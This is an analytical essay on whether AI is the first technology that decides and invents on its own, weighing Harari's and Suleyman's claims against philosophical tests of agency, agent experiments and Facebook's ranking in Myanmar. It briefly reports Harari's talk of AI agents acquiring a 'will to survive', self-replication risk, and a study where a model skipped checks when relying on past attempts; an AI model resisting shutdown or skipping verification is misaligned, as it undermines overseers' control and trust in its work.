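# The claim that AI is the first technology able to make decisions and generate ideas on its own

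## What Harari and Suleyman claim, and the four parts of the claim

Several well-known writers on AI hold that it differs in kind from every earlier invention because it can make decisions and generate ideas on its own. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Sapiens*, has done the most to spread this view. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, holds a related but more guarded view. Both contrast AI with tools. A tool is something whose user decides how to use it. An agent is a system that acts towards a goal and adjusts its actions based on their results.

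Harari uses the claim to argue that the history of printing or nuclear weapons is a poor guide to the dangers of AI, and that people could lose control to the technology itself, not only to whoever owns it.

### How Harari's wording changed

The part of the claim about ideas came first. In *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, a conference talk from April 2023, Harari (2023) said that printing presses, radios and televisions had spread what people created but "could never create something new by themselves", whereas AI could. He said much less about decisions and referred throughout to "new AI tools", although he also wondered whether the world was about to see its first "inorganic agents".

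By July 2023, Harari was making both claims together. After a United Nations summit in Geneva, Fortune (2023) paraphrased him as calling AI the first tool in human history able both to decide and to come up with ideas. That September, at the CogX festival in London, he made the claim about decisions in words that many people have since repeated: "It's the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself." *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he then said no atom bomb had that ability and that a human decided to bomb Hiroshima. On Stephen Colbert's television show in March 2024, he called AI the first "technology", rather than the first "tool", with both abilities, according to Fox News' *Colbert says he is 'ready' for AI*.

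In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his September 2024 book *Nexus*, Harari later said that AI "is not a tool. It's an agent." He explained that the inventor of a printing press decides what to print and the inventor of an atom bomb decides which cities to hit, but an AI starts to make such choices itself and in time chooses which new AIs to develop. He used the printing press again to illustrate the claim about ideas. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a piece for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he wrote that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it or compose a new holy book.

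The change of noun matters because it affects how readily the record of earlier tools can be applied to AI. In the 2023 wording, AI is a tool with an unusual ability, so the record still applies, with some allowance for the difference. In *Nexus*, that ability means AI is no longer a tool, which makes the record much easier to set aside. Yet Harari uses the printing press and the atom bomb as examples in both versions. He seems to have sharpened the contrast without adding evidence for it.

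Harari has kept to the sharper version since. Keio University's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), the organisers' report of a talk in March 2025, describes AI as making decisions "without our help or intervention", even about what to bomb. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a knife is a tool because its user chooses whether to make a salad or kill someone with it, whereas AI is "a knife that can decide by itself" and can also invent new kinds of knives (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). In London in October 2026, the journalist Maria Ressa remarked that people often compare AI to previous technologies. Harari answered that they usually do so "to downplay its importance, or the danger" (The Nerve, *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI*, 2026). His example was nuclear energy, where people decide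 whether it yields cheap electricity or mass death.

These contrasts all depend on who makes the last choice before a technology takes effect. Harari's argument requires only that a person always made that choice with presses and bombs, and that with AI there may be no person making it. He does not need to hold that the earlier technologies were safe or that anyone foresaw their effects on the world.

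His definitions require more than that. He gives the plainest ones in *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview for the Spanish newspaper *El País* (Jiménez Barca, 2026). A tool is "something in your hands that you have full control over", and an agent is "an entity that makes decisions". A driver on ice lacks full control, as does the crew of a failing reactor, so if tools require it, many old machines were never tools and AI is not the first invention to fail to qualify. The knife comparison works better with the simpler definition, under which the user only decides what the thing is for. Harari's definition of an agent is looser than the usual one, since it leaves out goals and adjustment to results.

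He also doesn't tie decisions to consciousness. At Davos he said that AIs have neither a body nor a mind, and that there is "zero evidence" that they feel anything. But in the same speech he described AI agents as acquiring a "will to survive", which suggests much more than choosing among options. A listener could therefore take his claim about machine decisions as either modest or very strong.

### Suleyman's version

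Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* (2023) covers AI alongside other fast-moving technologies. Its central concern is what he calls the containment problem, which the book's website describes as the task of keeping control over powerful technologies. He ascribes four features to the new wave. One is autonomy, meaning how much a system does without human instruction, approval or supervision. The others, according to chapter notes on the blog akos.ma, are asymmetry, hyper-evolution and omni-use.

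Suleyman also discusses the atom bomb in this book. In the extract that Rowe (2025) reproduces in *From the Page*, he writes that the bomb's makers could no more prevent a nuclear war decades later than Henry Ford could prevent a car accident. Harari uses the bomb to show that earlier inventions stayed under human control, whereas Suleyman uses it to show that inventions have always escaped their inventors' control, which makes the past his main evidence for worrying about AI.

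Harari and Suleyman can both be right about the bomb, because Harari's argument is about control over each use of a technology and Suleyman's is about control over the combined effect of all its uses. Somebody decides on each launch and somebody steers each car, but nobody decides how many cars a country will have in fifty years or how many will crash.

Suleyman moved closer to Harari in a TED talk in April 2024. He said he was no longer satisfied with his usual descriptions of AI as a general-purpose technology, like printing or steam, or as a tool to make people more productive. Suleyman (2024) proposed thinking of AI as "something like a new digital species" instead. He called AI "an infinite inventor" and said that AIs communicate in human languages, have memory and creativity, and can form rudimentary plans, whereas mere tools are "entirely subject to human control".

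Suleyman told the audience not to take the metaphor too literally. He also said AIs "can act autonomously if we allow them", a condition that Harari's statements lack. When Chris Anderson, the head of TED, pressed him afterwards about a species that could copy itself in nanoseconds, Suleyman conceded that this was a weakness of the metaphor. He thought self-replication was very unlikely to emerge by accident, but would come if engineers designed it in or failed to design it out. He thought they should leave it out. He has since argued that engineers should give AI no motives of its own.

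Both men think that "tool" is the wrong word for AI and that AI creates things. They also know each other's arguments well. Harari endorsed *The Coming Wave*, and in November 2026 the two discussed AI in a video for a Microsoft publication, The Humanist Review (*On the Eve of Abundance*, 2026). But Harari presents independence as part of what AI is, while Suleyman presents it as something that builders grant or withhold. They also disagree about how foreign AI is. Harari likes to say that AI stands for "alien intelligence". When Colbert objected that AIs are extensions of the people who made them, and said "They are us", Harari flatly denied it. A month later Suleyman ended his TED talk by saying almost the same thing as Colbert, that "AI is us", distilled from everything people have created, and in some senses not new.

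### The systems in question

Harari uses "AI" broadly. In the *Nexus* interview, he applies it to software that screens loan and job applications, weapons that pick targets, and chatbots such as ChatGPT. Elsewhere he adds social media feeds and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. These systems work in very different ways, so a statement that is true of one may not be true of the others. Much of the argument concerns recommender systems, large language models and AI agents.

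A recommender system is software that scores items and chooses which of them each user sees. Harari described the social media kind accurately in 2023: people make the stories and videos, and the AI selects those likely to get the most attention. In a typical design the software first gathers a few hundred or a few thousand candidate posts. For each one, a statistical model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to watch it to the end, share it, comment on it and so on. The software then combines the estimates into a score:

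score = w₁ × P(watches to the end) + w₂ × P(shares) + …

The company's engineers set the weights w₁, w₂ and so on to reflect how much the company values each reaction. Suppose that finishing a video has a weight of 1 and sharing it a weight of 10. A video with a 30% chance of being finished and a 2% chance of being shared scores 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. Another video, with chances of 40% and 0.5%, scores 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45, so it appears lower down even though more people would finish it. If both weights were 1, the order would be reversed. The user's reaction then goes into the data for the next round of training. There are billions of such choices a day, and no employee looks at them individually, but people chose the objective, the quantity that the system is built to increase. The issue in the case of Facebook and the Rohingya, the persecuted Muslim minority of Myanmar, is whether such a system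 can be said to decide anything.

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all of the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it spreads over thousands of possibilities after "Once upon a time there was a". Software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating this to build a reply. During training, an algorithm goes through a very large body of text and adjusts the numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Developers then usually train the network further on graded examples so that it follows instructions and completes tasks.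 Because the software draws at random from the probabilities, the same request can yield different replies, and many of them are sentences that nobody has written before. This is the basis for saying that language models create. However, a language model on its own does nothing between requests and can only return text.

An AI agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. Suppose a person asks an agent to find out why a shop's payment page keeps failing. The software sends the model this request and a list of commands the software can carry out, such as opening a file, running a program or searching the web. Engineers call these commands "tools". The model outputs a command to open the server's error log. The software opens the log, adds its contents to the text and sends all of the text back to the model. The model might then output a command to change a line of code, followed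 by one to test the page. If the test fails, the software adds the error message to the text, and the model uses it to produce the next command. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer instead of a command, or when the software reaches a limit on time or cost.

This arrangement meets the usual definition of an agent given at the start because it pursues a goal and adjusts to results. A person wrote the request but none of the steps. How far the system acts unsupervised depends largely on the surrounding software, which can require a person's approval for every command, only for risky ones, or for none. Suleyman's "if we allow them" is a fair description of this part of the engineering, at least while the restrictions hold.

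### Taking the claim apart

The claim that "AI is the first technology that makes decisions and generates ideas on its own" has four parts: "makes decisions", "generates ideas", "on its own" and "first". A technology can meet some of these without meeting the others. A recommender system decides what a billion people see but creates none of it. A language model that writes a poem produces something new, but does so at someone's request.

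"Makes decisions" could mean anything from sorting a list by score to weighing reasons. Harari's examples range across these meanings, and he seldom says which he has in mind. "Generates ideas" is similarly unclear about what counts as new and who has to find it new. His example in *El País* is AlphaGo, which he credits with inventing a new way to play Go, though the rules of the game and the aim of winning came from people.

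Both of these parts also risk being true only by definition. In an October 2024 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, Harari imagined a coffee machine that announces a drink it has invented, "Bestpresso", and has already poured a cup. Only then, he said, is it "really an AI", something that can decide and invent by itself. If the word means that, then any AI makes decisions and has ideas, and no experiment could show otherwise. The factual question is then how many of the products sold as AI meet that definition.

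"On its own" is a matter of degree, and Harari's choice of tense partly reflects this. At Davos he said that AIs "can actually make decisions by themselves", but that they "will soon be able" to make the ones needed to run a bank account or a corporation. In London, nine months later, he said that people are still in control for now. These statements are consistent if a machine can make many small decisions alone while people keep the power to stop it, but they are hard to reconcile with an AI that needs no human "help or intervention" at all.

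The last part of the claim, "first", is about history, so a single earlier machine that decided or invented by itself would refute it. Nearly all of Harari's comparisons are with things that plainly do neither, such as knives, presses, bombs and radios. He says little about thermostats, autopilots or the computer programs of the last century. The exception is a passage in the Davos speech about corporations, rivers and Hindu gods, some of which the law already treats as persons able to own property and sue. He argued that executives, shareholders or trustees made the real decisions in those cases, and that AI is the first candidate for legal personhood that could do without them. This comparison is more careful than the one with the knife, because a corporation at least appears to act. But a corporation is not a machine, and a counterexample to "first" is most likely to be found among older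 machines. Even then, Harari could still make the weaker claim that AI decides and invents across far more of life than any earlier machine.

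## What counts as a decision by a machine

Whether any older machine made decisions by itself depends on how strictly we define "decision". Philosophers often use the household thermostat as a test case because nobody disputes how it works. It compares the temperature of a room with a setting and switches the heating on or off with nobody watching. It decides when to heat the room in one sense of the word, but obviously not in another.

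People use the word "decision" in at least three senses. *Selection* means picking one output among several by a fixed or learned rule, as when a night porter lights a boiler whenever a gauge falls below a red line. A *goal-directed decision* means picking an action because of its expected effect on a goal. The porter makes one by noticing that the boiler has become slow and lighting it an hour earlier so that the building is still warm by seven. A *reflective choice* means picking an action for reasons, and towards goals, that the chooser can examine and revise. The porter makes one by asking why anyone heats an empty building on a Sunday and leaving the boiler off.

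Whether Harari's claim is true depends on the sense of "decision". If decisions are selections, AI certainly makes them, but thermostats, lifts and vending machines did so long before. If decisions are reflective choices, AI would have a good claim to be first, since no earlier machine comes close to making them, but it is doubtful that today's systems do. If decisions must be goal-directed, some AI systems probably make them, and whether they were the first depends on whether a few older machines that could learn also did.

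None of these senses requires consciousness by definition, and neither does Harari's claim.

### Explaining a machine by its goals

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett judged whether something has goals by how well goals explain what it does. His approach, which he called the intentional stance, means treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. People do this constantly with one another and also with chess programs, because they can predict a program's next move far better by assuming that it wants to protect its queen than by trying to work out what its circuits will do. For Dennett, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way counts as having beliefs and desires.

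In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply the idea to Smallville, a simulated village from 2023. Each villager was a language model with extra software that stored its observations in plain English and used the model to turn them into a plan for the day. One villager's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. That villager invited all the others, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these conversations would be very hard to explain without the party, since little else connects them. However, the goal came from the people who wrote the description.

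A common complaint about Dennett's view is that it makes agency depend on the observer. The philosopher Christian List, in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), keeps Dennett's method but treats a successful explanation as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in. Physicists likewise believe in gravity because it explains so much, though gravity exists apart from their explanations.

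List is after what he calls free will, by which he means something modest that involves no power to override the laws of nature. An entity has it if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it acts towards goals on the basis of states that work like beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: there are different things that it could do.
- *Causal control*: its belief-like and desire-like states make the difference to what it does.

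These three conditions describe a demanding version of goal-directed decision. They fall short of reflective choice, because an entity could meet all three without being able to revise its goals. List does not try to determine whether any current AI system qualifies, though he thinks there are good reasons to see many of them as having beliefs and desires in this sense.

The obvious objection is that a deterministic program could never have done anything else, because the state of the computer at one moment fixes its state at the next. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. A description in terms of beliefs and goals leaves out almost everything about the chips, so many different states of the chips fit it, and some may lead to one action while others lead to another. More than one action can therefore be possible at the level at which people explain choices,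 even though the exact state of the chips allows only one, and he would say the same about brains.

This seems right, but it is also true of dice. If we leave out the physical details of the throw, a die could land on any face, yet nobody thinks it chooses. Openness by itself therefore does little to show that something makes decisions, and List's account depends mostly on intentional agency.

Critics say that talk of a machine's beliefs is only a useful fiction, and that in reality there is just an algorithm. List replies that if such talk is useful, and especially if nobody can explain the system without it, this is good evidence that the beliefs are real. A complete account of the algorithm would not rule them out. A neuroscientist could describe a voter as a mass of firing neurons, and it would still be true that the voter chose a party because it promised lower taxes. List quotes Dennett's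 remark that people too are "made of mindless robots", meaning their cells.

He uses the same standard to exclude the thermostat. A mechanical explanation of what it does is simpler than saying that it "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer, and works just as well. He takes the same view of a basic chess computer that scores the legal moves and plays the highest-scoring one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute a similar view to Dennett himself, that beliefs and desires have to explain a thing *better* than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

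A problem with this standard is that whether a simpler explanation is available depends partly on how clever the explainers are. A system could seem to lose its agency when researchers find a simpler explanation of how it works, even though the system has not changed. List can say that only the evidence has changed, but then he needs to explain what it is evidence of.

Causal control is easier to investigate. By List's definition, an intention controls an action if the person would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. Researchers can try a comparable test on the many language models that write out their reasoning before they act, because that text can be altered. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted a rival action into the reasoning at various points. In 201 cases, this action differed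 from the one the model eventually took. The insertion changed the model's preferred action every time if the model had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7 at that point, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or more.

The written reasoning influences the action, though less once the model has nearly settled on one. This is evidence for part of what List requires. It does not show that the text records anything like a belief, and a model that changes its plan because someone else inserted a few words into its notes is a weak example of self-control.

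Another objection is that most AI systems do nothing until a person prompts them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm has argued for this reason that people should regard such machines as partners in a collaboration that humans start and supervise. List compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. On his account, a system can make choices while it is active even if someone else activated it. How long it stays active without supervision is a question about its autonomy.

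### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that depends less on who is explaining the system's behavior. It defines an agent as a system that would change how it responds to what it observes if its actions began to have different effects.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. A piece of cheese lies in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9, and in the left-hand square otherwise. A mouse that goes right can get the cheese in two ways: it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese is on the left. Adding the two gives its chance of success, and the same reasoning works for going left:

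P(cheese if it goes right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese if it goes left) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The mouse should aim right. If the experimenters instead usually put the cheese on the left, so that q = 0.1, the two results swap and the mouse should aim left. Changing the ice can have the same effect. If p falls to 0.25, the mouse usually slips, so it should aim left even though the cheese is still usually on the right. In general, aiming right beats aiming left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.4 in the original set-up and negative when exactly one of the probabilities is below a half.

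By this test, a mouse is an agent if it switches sides when it learns of such a change, but not if it goes right regardless, even if right has been the best direction all its life.

The mouse needs some way to find out about the change, so Kenton and colleagues imagine that it faces the same set-up repeatedly and can learn from earlier rounds. Moving the cheese only once, without the mouse knowing, would test nothing.

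The full procedure also checks why the behaviour changes. If the experimenters move the mouse to a random square whatever it does, and it still changes direction whenever they move the cheese, it must be responding to the cheese for some reason other than getting it. A similar step distinguishes ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, a cheese-seeking mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that it had cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

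Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to several borderline cases. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it is not an agent. A thermostat is not an agent either. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues also exclude most programs trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Such a program's policy is fixed after training, so if two buttons swapped functions, the program would go on pressing the old one.

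These answers change if the process that created a system counts as part of it. Designers who knew that the heater cooled the room would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together do adapt. Training with the buttons swapped would have produced a different policy, so the program and its training together also adapt. The behaviour is directed at a goal in both cases, but most of the directing happened earlier, when somebody designed the thermostat or ran the training.

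Including the process that created a machine can both support and weaken Harari's claim, because it brings in a decision-maker but may also bring in people. With a thermostat, the engineers are the only part that adapts, so the device cannot be said to decide "by itself". With a trained program, the part that adapts is an algorithm, although people choose its objective and when to run it.

Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables an analyst includes in the model. They illustrate this with recommender systems. Other researchers had suggested rewarding such a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. But engineers commonly build the model of the user from past clicks. If people began to react differently to what they saw, the new data would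 change the predictions, and training on those predictions would change the recommendations. By the causal test, the recommender and its training together would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even if the ranking rule stayed fixed between updates. The same issue arises with Facebook's ranking system.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, turn this yes-or-no definition into a scale. A system has "functional agency" if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. They exclude the thermostat because it cannot adapt. They rate a self-driving car above a language model at representing outcomes, because the car models what steering and braking will do, while the language model has only correlations between prompts and responses. They also point out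 that functional agency is independence in choosing how to pursue an objective. Choosing the objective itself independently is a stronger condition, much closer to reflective choice.

### Models that adapt within a conversation

Language models are hard to classify under the causal test. Their weights, the adjustable numbers in the network, normally stay fixed once people start using them, which seems to put them with the frozen policies. But their behaviour also depends on their input text, which in an AI agent includes the results of its own earlier actions. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that stores lessons from past tasks in an external library. In a dialogue in the paper, one speaker asks whether the model stays the same while the policy changes, because the memory changes.

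The answer depends on what counts as the policy. If the policy is the complete function from every possible history to an action, it never changes. The mouse might also fail by that standard, since its brain could be a fixed function from past experience to behaviour. Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn from earlier rounds, so it seems fair to let a language model learn from earlier parts of a conversation.

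Other researchers already think of agents this way. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt their policy, and it counts the surrounding software as part of the agent. *Zeva* (2026) applies the idea to robots. The robot's parameters stay fixed, but it records what it saw, what it did and what changed as a result, and uses this record to choose its next movement.

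There is good evidence that models learn from such records. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 109 tasks in four settings, such as repairing one code library or querying one database. They scored each task before the model could learn from it. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time without any memory of earlier tasks, and 49.4% of the time when its input text included its earlier attempts and their outcomes, with its weights unchanged. Updating the weights as well raised this only to 51.6%. But the settings never changed, so the model was learning how a stable world worked. It also often skipped checks on the current task when it had past attempts to rely on, which is risky if the world changes.

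*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) came much closer to the causal test. AI agents had to arrange meetings using three groups of software tools that all offered the same function. Only one group worked at a time, and the others returned only a failure message. At certain points in a 90-turn session, the working group changed without notice, while in control sessions it stayed the same. An agent could discover the change only by seeing its own calls fail. The main score was calculated by taking the share of calls that went to the working group after each change and multiplying these shares together, so an agent had to do well after every change to score highly.

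Four models behaved quite differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro tended to settle on one group early and keep using it, and it often failed the task when the working group changed. GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.14 on the main score but completed between 69% and 100% of its turns, depending on the sequence of changes, because it usually called the working group along with one or both of the others. This is a sensible way to hedge, but it wastes calls. It also makes the low score a poor guide to whether GPT-5.5 can adapt, since an agent that tries every group has less need to adapt.

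Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. The two weaker models, MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, barely improved. With the instruction, the two stronger models clearly adapted when the effects of their actions changed. It is less clear how much credit they deserve, because a person had told them the strategy.

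Results from simpler tasks are mixed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a card-sorting test in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. The sorting rule changes without notice, and the only feedback is "correct" or "incorrect". Google's Gemini and OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest median scores.

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model choose between two planets a hundred times in search of gold. When both planets yielded gold a quarter of the time, the models tended to settle on one and stay there. At the least random setting, they switched after only 3% to 9% of failures. When one planet yielded gold three times as often as the other, the models mostly found the better planet but seldom checked the other again.

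The odds never changed during these games, so the models lost little by sticking with one choice, and they had to answer with a single character, so they could not write out any reasoning. But a player that rarely re-checks will be slow to notice when its actions start to have different effects. Reasoning does not fully solve the problem. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that even leading reasoning models had limited success at using new meanings they had picked up from the text they were given. A model can hold information about a new situation without using it in its response.

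On balance, the better AI agents pass the causal test, though not reliably, when the feedback is clear and the instructions encourage them to act on it. They can therefore be said to make some goal-directed decisions, but they are not the first machines to do so. A few lines of code that repeat what worked and switch after a failure would pass Ye's version of the test. In the early 1950s the American engineer Claude Shannon built a mechanical mouse, Theseus, that learned its way through a maze by trial and error, and learned a new route if someone moved the walls. Within its maze it adapted to the results of its actions, and no person chose its turns. Today's AI agents differ from Theseus in the enormous range of goals and situations they can handle.

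### Stricter standards

Some critics think tests of this kind are far too easy to pass. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) quotes a television interview in which Harari repeated his claim, and replies that an agent must act with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, and that machines are not currently capable of these. The psychologist Albert Bandura gave much the same list for human agency. Roughly, forethought means letting expected results guide what one does now, and intentionality means forming plans and committing to them. Self-reactiveness means monitoring and correcting one's own conduct, and self-reflexivity means examining one's own thoughts and motives.

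Margaryan does not explain how anyone could test a machine for these features. An AI agent that writes a plan, tries it, sees it fail and rewrites it does something that at least resembles forethought, intentionality and self-reactiveness. Insisting that only people have real plans assumes the point in dispute. There are better grounds for doubting that machines have self-reflexivity. A language model can write fluently about its motives, but this is weak evidence that it has examined them, because it learned from many human discussions of that kind.

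Much of the article argues that people *should* treat AI as a tool and keep it firmly under human control. One can agree with that and still hold that AI makes goal-directed decisions. People keep dogs on leads, for example, because dogs decide where to go. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. They add that this kind of agency does not imply human-like intentions or moral responsibility.

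Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He treated deciding as calculation, which people can program a computer to do, and choosing as judgement, which draws on values and the experience of living a human life. By this definition, Harari is wrong that AI is the first technology to make decisions, because computers were already making them in 1976. A machine that could choose would be new, but Weizenbaum did not think calculation could ever amount to choice.

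Calculation and judgement seemed easier to tell apart when programmers wrote out every rule. Nobody writes the rules by which a language model compares two job applicants. *Against Coercion* (2026) uses a standard from the philosophy of free will, weak reasons-responsiveness, that fits such cases better. To meet it, a system must have a mechanism that, in at least some possible situations, can recognise a good reason to act otherwise and act on it. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to delete old files, and it stops at one because a note inside says a court has ordered the company to keep it. If the agent would have deleted the file without the note, it has responded to a reason. *Against Coercion* suggests that current language models arguably show some of this ability.

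That goes part of the way towards reflective choice, but a system could respond to reasons people give it without having any values of its own. Weizenbaum's main point was moral, and no experiment on a machine's abilities can refute it. He thought that people should not hand certain choices to computers, however well the computers perform.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes a similar distinction for language models. He argues that the randomness in how software picks each word is neither choice nor authorship. He also argues that a model's outputs have only derived meaning, like a map, which has meaning because people made it and use it to represent a place. In his view, moral responsibility requires an agent whose meanings are its own and who stands by what it does as a commitment.

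Keshet is right that randomness does not amount to choice, and List would agree, since in his account a perfectly predictable person can choose freely. They disagree about Keshet's argument that a model's operation is only a mapping from inputs to probable outputs. List would say that this describes the lower level and leaves open whether there are goals at a higher one. But Keshet is mainly concerned with responsibility, which List says requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will, so a machine could make goal-directed decisions without being to blame for them.

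The philosopher Luciano Floridi takes a position between the two camps. As List reports it, Floridi sees current AI as a new form of agency without human-like intelligence. In a 2004 paper, Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that artificial agents could have acted differently, because they interact with their surroundings, act autonomously and adapt. But they reserved free will for beings with special internal states, which only humans and perhaps superhuman beings have. List replies that his view and Floridi's would differ little if Floridi dropped this requirement. List also cites the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who think that people will one day regard today's language models as the first examples of general intelligence.

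Harari, who calls AI an "alien intelligence", would disagree with Floridi that AI lacks intelligence. But his argument about control depends only on AI having agency, which Floridi accepts. A system that acts towards a goal and adapts to obstacles can be hard to control whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

### The three senses applied to four machines

The table below applies the three senses to a thermostat, a model that ranks posts in a social media feed, a chatbot without tools, and an AI agent. The entries for goal-directed decisions are based on the causal test, so they depend on what one counts as part of the system. The entries for reflective choice are less certain because there is no agreed test for it.

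| | Selection | Goal-directed decision | Reflective choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, by a fixed rule | No, unless one counts its designers as part of the system | No |
| Ranking model | Yes, by learned scores | Not between updates; yes if one includes retraining on users' reactions | No; people set the objective |
| Chatbot | Yes, word by word from learned probabilities | Sometimes, when it changes its approach after feedback in the conversation | Doubtful; it responds to some reasons, but mostly ones that users supply |
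| AI agent | Yes, among possible commands | Often, though weaker models keep using actions that have stopped working | Doubtful; it revises its plans, but the main goal usually comes from a person |

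## Did Facebook's algorithms decide to spread hatred of the Rohingya?

Harari uses Facebook's news feed in Myanmar as an example of a machine that already makes decisions, with terrible results. In 2017 the country's army killed thousands of Rohingya and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Posts calling the Rohingya dogs and invaders had been spreading on Facebook for years.

The Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook’s Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar* reproduces a passage of *Nexus* in which Harari compares two Buddhist clerics to explain why such posts did so well. The abbot Vithuddha sheltered more than eight hundred Muslims in his monastery and told the mob outside that they would have to kill him too. The monk Wirathu used Facebook to stir up hatred of Muslims. Harari writes that "the algorithms were the kingmakers" in the battle for attention between people like these.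 He argues that they could have promoted cookery lessons or a sermon on compassion, but instead "decided to spread hate-filled conspiracy theories".

Harari concludes that the algorithms were more like newspaper editors than printing presses. The comparison is apt in one respect, because Facebook's software selected posts for every user much as an editor picks a few stories from a large pile and puts one on the front page, whereas a press prints whatever it is given. At the Commonwealth Club in California in October 2024, Harari said that by "decided" he meant that the algorithms put a post at the top of the news feed or chose which video would play next. He also said that the companies had set the goal of increasing user engagement, and that the algorithms found by trial and error that outrage achieved it.

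### The violence and the warnings

Discrimination against the Rohingya began decades before Facebook existed. When deadly riots broke out in Rakhine State in 2012, the International Crisis Group noticed inflammatory posts online but thought too few people had internet access for the posts to be decisive. Access then grew very quickly, and most people who went online used little besides Facebook.

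The first clear warning came in July 2014. According to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), a false rumour that two Muslim tea-shop owners had raped a Buddhist employee spread on Facebook, where Wirathu shared it. Two people died in four days of rioting in Mandalay. After repeatedly failing to reach Facebook's staff, officials blocked the site in the city.

Activists from Myanmar repeatedly warned Facebook between 2012 and 2017. Some travelled to its headquarters in California and said the company risked contributing to a genocide. Some warnings were specifically about ranking. In 2014 Matt Schissler, an academic based in Myanmar, wrote that the algorithms Facebook and Google used to filter content could create echo chambers and strengthen the justifications for mass violence.

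Facebook had rules against hate speech but hardly anyone to enforce them in Burmese. In mid-2014 it had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, who worked in Dublin. Amnesty International cites a count of five in April 2018, for 18 million users. Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher who worked in Myanmar, tested how quickly the company dealt with reports from users. Most took more than 48 hours to get an answer, if they got one at all, which was long enough for a post to go viral.

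Much of the hatred came from an organised campaign. A *New York Times* investigation in October 2018 found that hundreds of soldiers had created fake accounts and pages about news and celebrities, then flooded them with inflammatory posts when most people were online. The campaign had begun about five years earlier. According to the Ethics Centre, Myanmar had sent officers to Russia to learn online propaganda. Senior officers also posted under their own names. On 1 September 2017, a week into the worst of the violence, the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, announced on Facebook that Myanmar "has no Rohingya race". His official page had more than 1.3 million followers by the end of that year.

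The army had already attacked Rohingya villages in late 2016. Its much larger campaign began in August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked government forces. Soldiers killed and raped civilians and burned down hundreds of villages, and more than 80% of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine fled the country.

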